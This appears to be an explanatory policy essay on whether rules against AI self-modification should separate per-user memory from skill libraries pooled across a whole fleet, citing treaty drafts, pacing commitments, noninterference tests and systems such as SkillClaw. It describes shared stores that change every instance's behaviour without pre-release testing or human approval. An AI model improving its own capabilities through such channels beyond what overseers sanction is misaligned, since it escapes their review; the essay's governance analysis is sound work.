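# Per-User Memory and Fleet-Wide Pooled Learning in Rules on AI Self-Modification

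## Deployed models, stored memory and rules against self-modification

A deployed AI model is one that a company has finished training and now runs for customers. Usually the company fixes the model at release, and the model learns nothing from its users until the company trains and ships a new version. In many products, however, an assistant can now save notes in a file and read them back weeks later, which changes its behaviour without changing the model. The notes may record a user's preferences, a lesson from a failed task, or instructions for a job the assistant is likely to do again.

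Lasting change of this sort is called continual learning when it comes from a system's experience after release. It matters for policy because several groups want to ban or limit AI systems from changing or improving themselves. They worry about recursive self-improvement (RSI), a feedback loop in which a system makes itself more capable and then uses the added capability to improve itself again, faster than people can check the results. A self-modification rule is any proposed law, treaty term or company commitment that would impose such a ban or limit.

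Stored memory is an awkward case for rules against self-modification. A note that an assistant keeps about one user's filing system looks harmless, but a library of working methods that every copy of a model reads from and writes to, for every customer, looks much more like a system improving itself. A rule could permit the note and restrict the library. Whether it should depends on what pooling adds, what it risks, and whether anyone can define the distinction in writing and check that it is followed.

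### How behaviour changes when the weights do not

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of weights, which are hundreds of billions or sometimes trillions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats this many times. Running the trained model, called inference, does not change the weights.

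When someone opens a conversation, the provider starts an instance, which is a running copy of the model that serves one conversation or task. The fleet is all the instances a provider runs for all its users. Instances can share identical weights and still behave differently because each has its own context, which is the model's current input, including instructions, messages, documents and tool results. The context window is the maximum amount of context the model can take in at once.

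A model with weights θ and context c draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | θ, c), so a change in either θ or c changes what it is likely to do. Ordinarily c does not persist after the conversation ends, and the next instance starts without it.

A memory store removes that last limitation. It holds text, code or data outside the weights, which one instance can write and later instances can read. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant in March to fix a bug. The assistant runs the tests from the wrong folder, they fail, and the programmer corrects it. Without a store, an instance that starts work in April is just as likely to make the same mistake. If there is a store, the March instance saves a note saying which folder to use, and software loads that note into the April instance's context before it begins. The distribution is now p(· | θ, c, m), where m is the loaded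 note and θ is unchanged.

The note can also be a skill, which is a stored procedure, in prose or code, that an agent loads when a task needs it. An agent is a model set up to take actions with tools as well as to answer. If the skill contains a working program, an instance that could not have written the program can still run it. A collection of skills that agents search, use and revise is a skill library. So even with frozen weights, a model may behave differently next month and may be able to do things it cannot do today.

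### Where the learning sits, and who shares it

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the mechanisms by what changes. In the first level, CL1, a system learns in context. It responds differently because of information it took in over the turns of a single session, and the effect ends with that session. In CL2, the system can write to a store and consult it in later sessions, while its weights stay the same. Chatbot memory, agent skills and agents that edit their own files belong here. In CL3, experience after release changes the system's own parameters, most obviously its weights.

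One formal description covers all of these. After turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z(s,t), which may include past messages, memories and weights. Each input, output and piece of feedback updates the state, and the system draws its answer to a question x from p(· | z(s,t), x). Under this description, a frozen system is one whose state never changes, so its answer depends on x alone. This is stricter than the common usage, which requires only that the weights be fixed. An assistant with fixed weights and a memory file is frozen only in the common sense. A saved note and an altered weight also have the same standing in this description, since both are parts of z.

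The boundaries between levels are not always clear. Pacchiardi and colleagues place changes to an agent's architecture, such as how its component models connect, under CL3, although an agent might make such a change by editing ordinary code. They also leave out one-off fine-tuning (further training that a user orders) and new versions from the provider, because neither is continuous or automatic.

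That second exclusion covers the way companies already learn from their whole user base. They collect feedback, train a new version on it, test the version and release it. With a shared store, a system can learn from all users without a release, and so without the testing that normally comes before one. Something similar is happening with weights. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

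Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that CL2 and CL3 can run independently for different users or be centralised, while CL1 naturally belongs to the individual user. This passing remark matters more for self-modification rules than the paper's main argument, which concerns how to test systems that keep changing. Where the learning is stored is therefore a separate question from who shares it. A provider can offer per-user memory, which one user's instances write and only that user's instances read; per-deployment memory, which stays inside one customer organisation or installation; or pooled memory, in which what one user's instances learn changes how instances behave for other users. In principle, it has the same options with weights.

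Per-user memory and a single fleet-wide store affect users differently. In the standard picture of a released model, which Pacchiardi and colleagues say is eroding, the same input yields the same distribution of outputs for every user at any time. With per-user memory, each person's assistant changes over time, and different people's assistants become less alike. A fleet-wide store loaded identically for everyone also changes the assistant over time, but all users get the same system on any given day.

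### What the proposed rules reach

The main proposals seem aimed mostly at training runs and at AI systems doing AI research. Whether they also cover a memory store depends on what triggers each rule.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and further training of existing models above 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. An instance that saves a lesson to a file does not optimise parameters,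 so even a million lessons saved across a fleet would add nothing to its count of training operations.

The gap is explicit in a neighbouring definition, which covers the "methods used to create frontier models" but excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Loading a stored note into the context is mechanically a kind of prompting.

Article VIII of the draft, however, restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence, and its first example is better methods of training general-purpose systems. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues extend the concern to inference algorithms. A team that invented a much better way for agents to learn from a shared store might therefore be doing restricted research. A fleet that merely added to such a store during ordinary work would less clearly be doing research at all, and the article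 exempts research on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities. The treaty's technical body could settle the point later, since it can propose new boundaries for restricted research. Its director could impose an urgent change immediately, but the change would need the governing council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

So the draft may cover the invention of memory methods, but it mostly does not cover their use. Neither its training limits nor its research restrictions distinguish private learning from pooled learning. Scher and colleagues identify a related weakness when they warn that innovations making "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" would put the agreement at serious risk. A highly effective shared skill library would fit that description, though they do not mention one.

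Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has proposed a rule that also starts from training but restricts how the new model is used. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. Whenever it finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model in work meant to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this commitment and finds it hopelessly inadequate.

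A waiting period of this form does little to restrict stored memory. The period starts when training ends, but a skill library that improves every day has no equivalent end date. The restriction also covers help with future models, whereas a stored lesson mainly helps later instances of the current model. The case is harder when a new model inherits the library its predecessor wrote. The old model has then contributed to the new one's abilities, but its own waiting period ended long before. The terms of the waiting period do not distinguish between learning that serves one user and learning that serves all users.

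Other parts of the outline might apply indirectly to a memory store. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the outline's principles. Such evaluators could presumably inspect what a fleet had stored, but inspection alone would not limit what it stores.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years, includes the condition that no AIs improve AIs. The plan limits this condition to "found systems", which are found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people, so that it does not cover ordinary software. ChatGPT is a found system under this definition because gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, found its weights.

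When applied to a memory store, the condition gives different answers depending on how it is read. If it requires only that a found system made the improvement, a model that writes a useful skill for later instances breaks the rule. A model that notes one customer's preferred date format arguably breaks it too, though it is hard to believe anyone intended that. If the product must itself be a found system, a page of instructions does not break the rule, because no optimisation procedure searched for it (though no person wrote it either). A library that an automated search revises against a score would be harder to classify. Who else can read the page does not matter on either reading, so the condition and its definition do not distinguish private from pooled learning.

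The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* gives a working definition for a policy project, with no rule attached yet. It covers an AI system that improves its own architecture, training process or underlying code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A library of executable skills might count as underlying code, but prose advice probably would not, even if it had the same effect on the work. The project's stated aims are broader, since they include monitoring systems that can "modify their own behavior", which a memory store clearly allows. But the project's description does not mention memory or pooling, and its team concedes that there is no consensus on what oversight should look like.

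In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,200 signatories the day after publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this is a request to prepare mechanisms and not a call to slow down now. The request does not refer to stored memory or to users. The designers of those tools would have to decide whether a fleet that improves its own skill library is engaged in "automated AI development".

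### Two candidate lines

No published law, treaty draft or company commitment appears to permit memory that serves one user while restricting memory pooled across users. The per-user line is therefore best treated as a candidate rule, with no known advocates whose reasons could be examined. In its simplest form, the rule would let an instance learn through a memory store if only the same user's instances can read what it writes. If the learning changes how instances behave for other users, the provider would have to refrain or meet some further condition. Per-deployment memory falls between these cases, and anyone drafting the rule would have to decide how to treat it. The rule's obvious attraction is that it restricts learning according to how many people it can affect, since a lesson in a private store affects one person's assistant while the same lesson in a fleet-wide store may affect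 millions. The obvious drawback is that millions of assistants may each have to learn the same lesson separately.

The main alternative is a rule that restricts only changes to the model's weights and leaves stored memory alone, whether private or pooled. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) does not propose this rule, but it supplies the reasoning for one. Under the heading "This Is Not RAG or Memory" (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents into the context), the post reserves the term continual learning for systems whose weights change. It argues that the difference matters for safety because someone can delete a harmful retrieved document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Being able to delete harmful text is a real advantage, and a rule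 limited to weights would also fit the definitions in the draft treaty, which counts training operations because they are relatively easy to measure. But the argument is about undoing a change after somebody has noticed it, and it does not show that changes made through text are small, that anyone will find the bad entry among a great many good ones, or that deleting an entry undoes what instances did while it was there. Fazl Barez, who wrote the post, also co-authored Pacchiardi's paper, which counts storage as a full level of continual learning.

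The weights line and the general per-user line agree on many cases. Both would allow a private note, and both would restrict a provider from continually retraining one set of weights on everybody's conversations. They disagree about weights adapted for a single user, which only the weights line would restrict, and about text shared across the whole fleet, which only the per-user line would restrict. The disagreement over shared text is more pressing because providers can build a shared store with the models they already run.

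## One user, one organisation or every copy: what counts as pooled memory

A rule that permits private memory and restricts pooled memory depends on how widely a stored lesson is shared. Suppose an instance learns something useful while working for user A. The lesson could be stored at any of six scopes, ordered from narrowest to widest by whose later sessions can use it.

| Scope | Whose later sessions can use the lesson | Term |
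|---|---|---|
| Session | No one's, because the lesson ends with the conversation | In-context learning |
| User | A's own | Per-user memory |
| Team | A's and those of close colleagues | A narrow form of per-deployment memory |
| Customer organisation | Everyone's at A's company or installation | Per-deployment memory |
| Several organisations | Those of users at some other companies too | Pooled memory |
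| Fleet | Those of every user the provider serves | Fleet-wide pooled memory |

Team and company stores also pool what different people's instances learn, but only within one customer. Some customers are so large that this limit doesn't reliably indicate the scale of the pooling.

### Who writes, who reads and who approves

Developers use the word "shared" for several arrangements, some of which involve no learning from other users. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, use it for per-user memory shared among agents that all serve one person. One agent records the person's lasting preferences, another records the current task, and a third answers questions with both sets of notes in its context.

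A store can also have many readers without pooling anything. Claude Managed Agents is a service on which developers build and run their own agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, part of its documentation, suggests attaching one read-only store of standards and domain knowledge to many sessions. If only the developer's staff write to that store, nothing A does will alter it. But the default setting is read-write, which lets information pass from A to everyone else who has the store attached, because what one session writes appears in the others.

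Reviewing changes to memory does not determine whether that memory is pooled. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process in which a model goes through past sessions and reorganises the memory drawn from them. Developers can let it update memory automatically or review the changes first. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run takes an existing store and up to 100 session transcripts and produces a new store, leaving the old one untouched, so a developer can discard the result. The memory is still per-user if all the transcripts come from one user and only that user's sessions load the new store, but it is pooled if they come from a hundred users who all get the new store. A reviewer may well stop a bad lesson, but an approved lesson from one user still changes what other users' instances do.

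The per-user line concerns who writes to a memory and who can then read it. A rule might require approval before a reader can access what a writer has stored.

### An exact test

Memory is per-user if deleting user A's whole history would leave the distribution of outputs to user B unchanged. To write this down, let h be the record of everything that all users have done, let h∖A be the same record with A's part removed, and let x be B's next request. The weights θ stay fixed, so that the test concerns memory and not training. The condition is

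p(y | θ, x, h) = p(y | θ, x, h∖A)

for every output y, every request x, every possible history h and every pair of different users A and B.

Computer security researchers call this condition noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each of them some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing all of the first group's commands from any sequence never changes the output the second group sees at the end. The machine in this definition is deterministic, but a language model draws its answers at random, so the version for memory compares probability distributions instead of single outputs.

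Goguen and Meseguer give an example that is close to a skill library. Suppose the commands that create, change or delete a certain file do not interfere with a given user. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to this user that it does not exist, whatever other people have done to it. Likewise, if A's instance saves a skill, B's instance must find no trace of it.

The words "every possible history" are needed because stores often merge duplicates. Suppose A and another user, C, each teach their assistants the same lesson, and a pooled store keeps one copy. Deleting A's history changes nothing for B, because C's contribution still supports the entry, so the store looks private on this record. It fails the test because in another possible history only A taught the lesson, and deleting A's history there would affect B. An examiner with only the actual record could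 catch the problem by deleting every user's history except B's at once. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, similarly describes isolation as requiring that each user of a shared computer see behaviour indistinguishable from that of an unshared machine. For memory, this means B's assistant behaves as if B were its only user.

The same test defines the wider scopes when applied to organisations instead of individuals. A memory store shared within one company fails the test between two colleagues but passes it between two companies. The test can also be applied to each direction separately, which is useful because some products let information flow only one way. Claude Tag, an assistant that works inside a team's chat channels, keeps its memory by channel, not by person. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, in a private channel it reads the memory shared across the workspace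 but saves only to that channel's own store. Work in public channels can therefore change what happens in the private one, but not the reverse. Goguen and Meseguer call a group invisible when its members can see others without being seen. They also allow policies under which two groups may communicate only through a named channel, and a drafter could use such a policy to permit transfers that pass through a reviewer.

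The test needs some practical limits. Goguen and Meseguer leave out whatever users learn outside the system, so if A explains a trick to B over lunch and B then teaches it to an assistant, nobody has broken the rule. If A's heavy use of the servers slows B's answers, that would count as interference on a strict reading, but a drafter would presumably want to exclude it.

Pressing a delete button is also a weaker test than it may seem. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state over time, raises the same problem for stores that summarise their own contents, where a deleted record can survive in something derived from it. The proper test is to compare the system with a run in which A never used it, which takes two runs, so a single log is not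 enough.

A product may also fail the test by accident. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how the memory service Mem0 keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and separates them with filters on the user's identifier, so the separation depends on having the right identifier. Lum and Zhang found during development that when they used an agent's own identifier in place of the user's, memories from different users contaminated one another.

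### Why differential privacy is a different standard

Noninterference forbids any influence from A to B. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing results drawn from personal data, only limits how large the influence can be. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's records, and let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

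Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that no individual can change the probabilities much. If ε is zero, the probabilities must be equal, which is noninterference again, so the procedure can learn nothing from anyone.

Suppose a popular testing tool silently skips some tests unless the programmer sets a certain flag. A provider counts the users whose instances have discovered this, adds random noise to the count, and puts the lesson in every user's store if the noisy total reaches 300. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10. Since one user can change the count by at most one, ε is 1/10.

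In a borderline case, 299 other users have made the discovery. The chance that the lesson reaches B is about 45% without A and 50% with A. The ratio is about 1.105, or e^0.1, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy. It fails noninterference because A has changed the chance that the lesson reaches B.

Now suppose 400 users have made the discovery, including A. Removing A changes the chance of release by about two in a million, and nobody could tell from B's assistant whether A took part. But removing all 400 reduces the chance from near certainty to less than one in a trillion. The fleet has learned from its users as a group, although no single user has much effect on the result. With per-user memory, B's assistant would have the flag in memory only if B's own sessions had revealed it, and removing A or all 400 would make no difference.

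In differential privacy, the privacy loss, ε, adds up when the same person contributes to many lessons, so a provider with a large library of lessons would have to add more noise or accept a weaker guarantee. Even a strong guarantee would not limit how much the fleet as a whole learns, so a self-modification rule based on differential privacy would protect privacy well but barely restrict self-improvement.

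### The privacy line and the capability line

People who design shared memory usually separate personal information from what can be shared. Rules on self-modification address a different concern. For example, user A might correct a coding assistant twice in one session, and the assistant learns that the testing tool needs a particular flag and that A likes underscores in variable names.

Privacy is a reason to keep the naming preference with A, but the lesson about the flag can go to everyone because it contains nothing personal. Yet a self-modification rule is meant to catch that lesson, since sharing it would make every instance a little better at its work. Sharing A's taste in variable names doesn't raise the same concern, because it would annoy other users without making the fleet any more capable.

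Existing designs separate private from shared memory according to privacy. *AIM* (2026), a framework for systems with many agents and users, puts user preferences in private memory and sends whatever is "explicitly marked as shared or beneficial to all" to shared memory. Glean, which makes a workplace search and agent product, is stricter. Its *Trace learning for self-improving agents* lists what the system keeps in the memory that a whole company shares: tool names, the order in which agents use them, templates for their settings, and types of query. The system leaves out users' prompts, document contents, titles, email addresses and other sensitive fields. This seems a sensible way to protect employees, and what remains is mostly know-how.

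Developers may also get better performance by sharing procedures between users while keeping preferences private. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that shares procedures but leaves preferences in each user's own store. A shared procedure may include a reminder to check how the current user names things, but the answer comes only from that user's store. Across the four models tested, sharing raised the rate of correct steps on a web-navigation benchmark by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over memory confined to one user. The researchers also tried a version that let agents see other users' preferences, with labels showing whose they were. On a benchmark of personalised tasks such as deliveries and travel, that version's average success rate was lower than ShareMem's for all four models. An audit of its failures found agents applying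 other people's preferences despite the labels and explicit instructions not to.

The usual remedies differ too. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a study of memory extraction with synthetic users, found low leakage between users but cautions that this does not justify deployment without access control and a privacy review. It recommends obtaining consent before sharing anyone's experience and letting people inspect and delete what a system learned from them. These are reasonable protections for A, but they do not address the combined effect of a million consenting users on what the fleet can do.

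The noninterference test blocks both of A's notes, so it is broader than a rule about capability needs to be. But it means no one has to sort preferences from procedures, which is often difficult. For example, a note that one company leaves returns out of its revenue figures records a local convention and also makes an agent's financial answers more accurate.

### How permissions can enforce a scope

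*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how software can enforce scopes within an organisation. The framework, developed at the consultancy Accenture, keeps two changing lists of permissions. One records which users may call on which agents, and the other which agents may use which resources, such as databases. Each stored fragment carries a permanent record of when it was created, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used.

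When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read a fragment m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u,t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a,t).

A(m) is the set of agents that helped create fragment m, and A(u,t) is the set that user u may call on at time t. R(m) is the set of resources behind the fragment, and R(a,t) is the set that agent a may use at time t. In one simulated company, only the strategy director could consult every agent. A fragment that the finance agent drew from its forecasts could reach the director, but not a market researcher with no access to that agent. Because the check uses current permissions, revoking someone's access also hides from them fragments that other people created earlier.

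The framework records which user contributed a fragment, but this condition depends on whether the reader could have gone to the same sources, not on the user's identity. Two colleagues with equal permissions can therefore use each other's shared fragments, and their memory fails the noninterference test. Rezazadeh and colleagues intend this sharing because it saves work. In a test where five users had full access and half their queries overlapped, shared memory cut calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61% compared with isolated memory, with average accuracy above 90%.

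Each user also has a private tier that no one else can read. Before a fragment enters memory, a language model can redact or paraphrase it according to written instructions. The access check compares sets, so it should be reliable if the records are right. Redaction depends on a model's judgement, and Rezazadeh and colleagues accept that hallucinations could occasionally cause policy breaches. Their study used a fairly small number of simulated users.

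The same mechanism could enforce a self-modification rule if it also checked who contributed each fragment. Memory would be per-user if the contributor had to be the current user, and per-deployment if the contributor only had to work for the same organisation. Merged fragments would have to keep the names of all their contributors, because otherwise a summary of many people's sessions could be mistaken for one person's. Ding and colleagues list a related principle for stored state, "scope non-expansion", under which processing a record should not allow it to affect additional people.

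### Where existing products fall

ChatGPT's memory store is per-user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that it consists of details that users ask the assistant to remember and information from their past chats. *Isolated but Exposed* reports that OpenAI ties each memory to one account and that Anthropic does the same for Claude. However, according to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" turned on. By default, it does not train on content from business and education customers. One user's memories therefore do not affect another user while the model's weights stay fixed, but they may help train the model that the other user uses later. A per-user rule that covered only memory stores would not prevent this.

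ThoughtSpot sells Spotter, an assistant that answers questions about business data. ThoughtSpot's *Spotter personal memory* describes two stores, one personal and one shared. Any user can create personal memory, for example by stating a job title or a preference for tables, and it affects only that user's sessions. Shared memory belongs to a single organisation and holds business definitions and query patterns. It applies to everyone who uses the same data model, but only people with a special permission can manage it. If the two conflict, the personal entry takes priority.

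Glean also keeps two levels of memory. It shares strategies for using tools across a whole company, but uses an individual's templates and writing style only for that person. Glean says it never generalises learning across enterprises. It differs from ThoughtSpot mainly in how it creates memories. Its software replays past tasks with a stronger "teacher" agent and several ordinary "student" agents, compares their results, and turns the best strategies into short written memories. If it cannot resolve a factual disagreement between the runs, it stores nothing. The checks Glean describes are automated, so one employee's work can change how a colleague's agent behaves without anyone approving that particular lesson.

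Memory in Claude Managed Agents has no fixed scope. The developer decides which memory stores to attach, up to eight per session, and Anthropic suggests one for each end user, team or project. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation beside a read-write store for each user, with a log that shows which session wrote a memory. A developer could also attach a single read-write store to every session of a popular app. Anthropic confines each store to the developer's workspace, so from its point of view the memory stays with one customer. But that customer's users may work for hundreds of unrelated companies, and a lesson from one company could change the results for all the others. A rule that refers to "one organisation" would have to specify whether it means the company that builds the app or the companies that use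 it.

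## How a shared skill library learns from many users

Developers of shared skill libraries repeatedly collect evidence from many users' sessions, edit the skills, test the edits and send the result back to all the users. They have to choose what goes into the library, because copying in every user's notes would soon fill it with duplicates and with habits that suit only one person.

### Where skill libraries came from

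Besides instructions, a skill can contain supporting resources, such as reference files or scripts, and conditions for when an agent should use it, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). People write many skills by hand. One public platform, SkillsMP, holds more than 700,000 skills.

Agents have also built libraries for themselves. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues made in 2023 to play Minecraft, saved its successful attempts as programs it could run again. Agent Workflow Memory, by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues in 2024, extracted reusable routines from an agent's past work on websites. Neither method shared anything between users.

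### The SkillClaw loop

*SkillClaw* extended the idea to a group of users. Ma, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba released the system in April 2026. It runs with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use a computer's files, browser and email, and with several similar agents. The users never interact with one another and don't need to do anything beyond their normal work.

The loop starts when software on each user's computer, running between the agent and its language model, records the whole session: the request, every action, every result or error message, and the final answer. The actions and their results matter most because faults in a skill are usually procedural. An agent may send a badly formatted argument or call two tools in the wrong order, and the final answer will not show the mistake. The software then uploads the session to shared storage.

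A central server groups the sessions by skill. If K_i is the set of skills that session τ_i used, the group for skill s is

G(s) = {τ_i : s ∈ K_i}.

A session that used three skills appears in three groups. Sessions that used no skill go into a separate group, which the server searches for recurring procedures worth making into new skills.

Ma and colleagues call this grouping a "natural ablation", after the practice of removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. Suppose five users load the same skill for summarising reports. It works for three and fails for the two who keep their files in a different folder. Since all five had the same instructions, the instructions alone cannot explain the difference, and comparing the sessions suggests that the folder is the cause. A single user who always kept files in the same folder would not discover that the skill depends on it.

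Users were not assigned to tasks at random, as they would be in an experiment, so the two failures might have some other cause. Everyone in G(s) also used the skill, so the group can show where the skill works but not whether people would have done better without it.

Next, an AI agent that Ma and colleagues call the evolver reads each group and refines the skill, creates a new one or skips. It reads successes and failures together, leaving what worked in the successful sessions unchanged and trying to fix the repeated failures. Under its instructions, it should prefer small edits, skip when in doubt and consider whether the skill was at fault. If an agent ignored a correct instruction, rewriting the instruction won't help. The instructions describe a good skill as one that contains facts about the working environment that an agent could not guess, such as a port number or a required filename,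 and leaves out general advice.

The system tests new versions of skills overnight on users' idle machines. It picks relevant tasks from the day's sessions and runs them with both the old and new versions of a skill. Only the skill changes between runs, so the comparison is controlled. A model compares the outcomes, and the new version replaces the old only if it did better. In the morning every agent downloads the updated library, and the day's work produces the next batch of evidence.

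An agent's results vary from run to run, so some useless or harmful edits will pass the test by luck. Ma and colleagues argue that the library cannot get worse because only improvements pass, but that follows only if the test is always accurate.

The software that Alibaba released is also less strict than the system in the paper. According to its documentation (AMAP-ML, *SkillClaw*), the server by default publishes an edited skill directly to the shared library, and it tests skills on idle machines only if the operator turns that option on. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of skill libraries that go wrong, therefore classes SkillClaw as "ungated".

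Alibaba Cloud's *SkillClaw × Nacos* describes a more cautious arrangement for companies. A registry called Nacos holds each new skill as a draft, scans it for sensitive information and dangerous commands, and releases it after review. In the demonstration, one person corrects the format of a weekly report over three rounds of conversation, and the system turns the corrections into a skill for the whole team. The design's main selling point is that it pools evidence from many users, but one user's corrections are evidently enough to change the shared library.

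### One skill on its way through the loop

In the trial of SkillClaw, agents doing search tasks often failed before the search began because they could not handle their input files. On the first night, the evolver wrote a skill called validate-file-existence, which instructs an agent to confirm that a file exists before reading it or passing it to a model that handles images. The skill passed its test, and the system sent it to all eight users. The next day, the score for search tasks rose from 22.7% to 30.0%.

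Knowing that a file is missing does not finish the task. On the second night, the evolver proposed a companion skill for listing the surrounding folder and looking for a misnamed file instead of giving up, but it failed its test. On the fourth night, the evolver combined the two ideas in a stronger check, and on the sixth it tried a skill for finding the real input file elsewhere in the workspace. Both also failed, so the simple check from the first night stayed in use.

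This lesson is worth sharing because missing files cause problems for all users. It is also basic, and a stronger model might do the check without a reminder.

### What the trial measured

Ma and colleagues simulated eight users for six days. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model powered the users' agents, the evolver and the overnight tests. The tasks came from *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 long practical jobs such as negotiating a meeting time by email or making a poster from a research paper. The jobs fall into six categories, and Ma and colleagues report results for four of them.

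| Category | Tasks in benchmark | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Days 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 6 | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 11 | 22.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11 | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 10 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

The benchmark gives partial credit. If each score covers the whole category, the total gains are worth between 0.4 of a task (social interaction) and 1.3 tasks (search).

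Two categories stopped improving after the first night. Counting each category separately, the evolver proposed new text on 19 of 24 nights, and the proposals from six of those nights passed the overnight test. In creative work, the skill it wrote on the first night passed, and those from the next five nights were rejected. Perhaps the easy faults ran out quickly, since there were so few tasks.

A more worrying problem is that some of the gains came when no skill had changed. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after the third night, when the evolver had proposed nothing. The system had retested the same library, got a better result and recorded it as the new best. The whole safety gain also came from a retest. The score stayed at 24% through three nights of accepted edits, then rose to 32% when the system retested the unchanged library. The earlier edits may have helped without this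 showing in the first measurements. But since the same library got both scores, chance alone can apparently move a score by eight points, which is more than the whole gain in social interaction. The system also carries its best result forward, so luck can raise the reported scores but never lower them.

Ma and colleagues describe the search category as progressing from file checks to planning searches under constraints. Their own record of the nightly decisions doesn't support the claim about planning, because the planning skill failed the test.

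The safety result needs careful reading for another reason. The benchmark's safety tasks include resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents and spotting leaked passwords, but the skills the system accepted in this category explain what to do when an upload fails in Git, a tool for managing code, and how to copy a code repository into the right folder. Ma and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as a gain in reliability.

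They also ran a smaller test with three requests of their own and a single round of editing. The average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the new skill supplied facts the agent had lacked, such as where to put the file and in what format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Shared skills seem to help most when an agent is missing a specific fact about its surroundings.

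### The comparison that SkillClaw lacks

Anyone writing a rule that restricts pooling needs to know how much better eight users do with one shared library than with eight private ones. The SkillClaw trial does not show this, because all eight users shared a library and the only baseline is the first day, before any learning. The file check might well have appeared in a private library as soon as one user's agent ran into a missing file.

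Running the comparison would have been easy. AMAP-ML's documentation explains how to operate the same loop for one person on one machine, and describes the move to several users as "mostly a sharing-config change". (This is also a warning to anyone drafting a rule, since the permitted and the restricted version of a product may differ by a few settings.)

*From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compared agents that had a growing skill library with agents whose library stayed empty, in four desktop applications. In Writer, a word processor, the agents with the growing library finished 11.8 percentage points ahead. But they had already been 9.1 points ahead during the opening rounds, when neither group had any skills. Without those early measurements, readers would have credited the library with nearly all of the gap.

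So SkillClaw provides some evidence that editing skills based on experience helps a fairly weak agent, but no evidence about what pooling experience from many users adds.

### Sending edits instead of transcripts

*FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, June 2026) did compare pooled learning with private learning. Its system also drops SkillClaw's upload of complete session records, which many users would object to. The name refers to federated learning, in which many devices help train one model by sending adjustments to its weights while their data stays at home. In FederatedSkill, the devices send edits to skills instead.

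Each user's agent, or client, has its own skill library. After a task, the client's own model reads the trajectory and writes a patch, which lists files to add, replace or delete and includes the task score and a one-sentence explanation. The model has instructions to leave out names, identifiers and task-specific values. The client keeps the trajectory and sends the server the patch with a short profile, which names the client's model and its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

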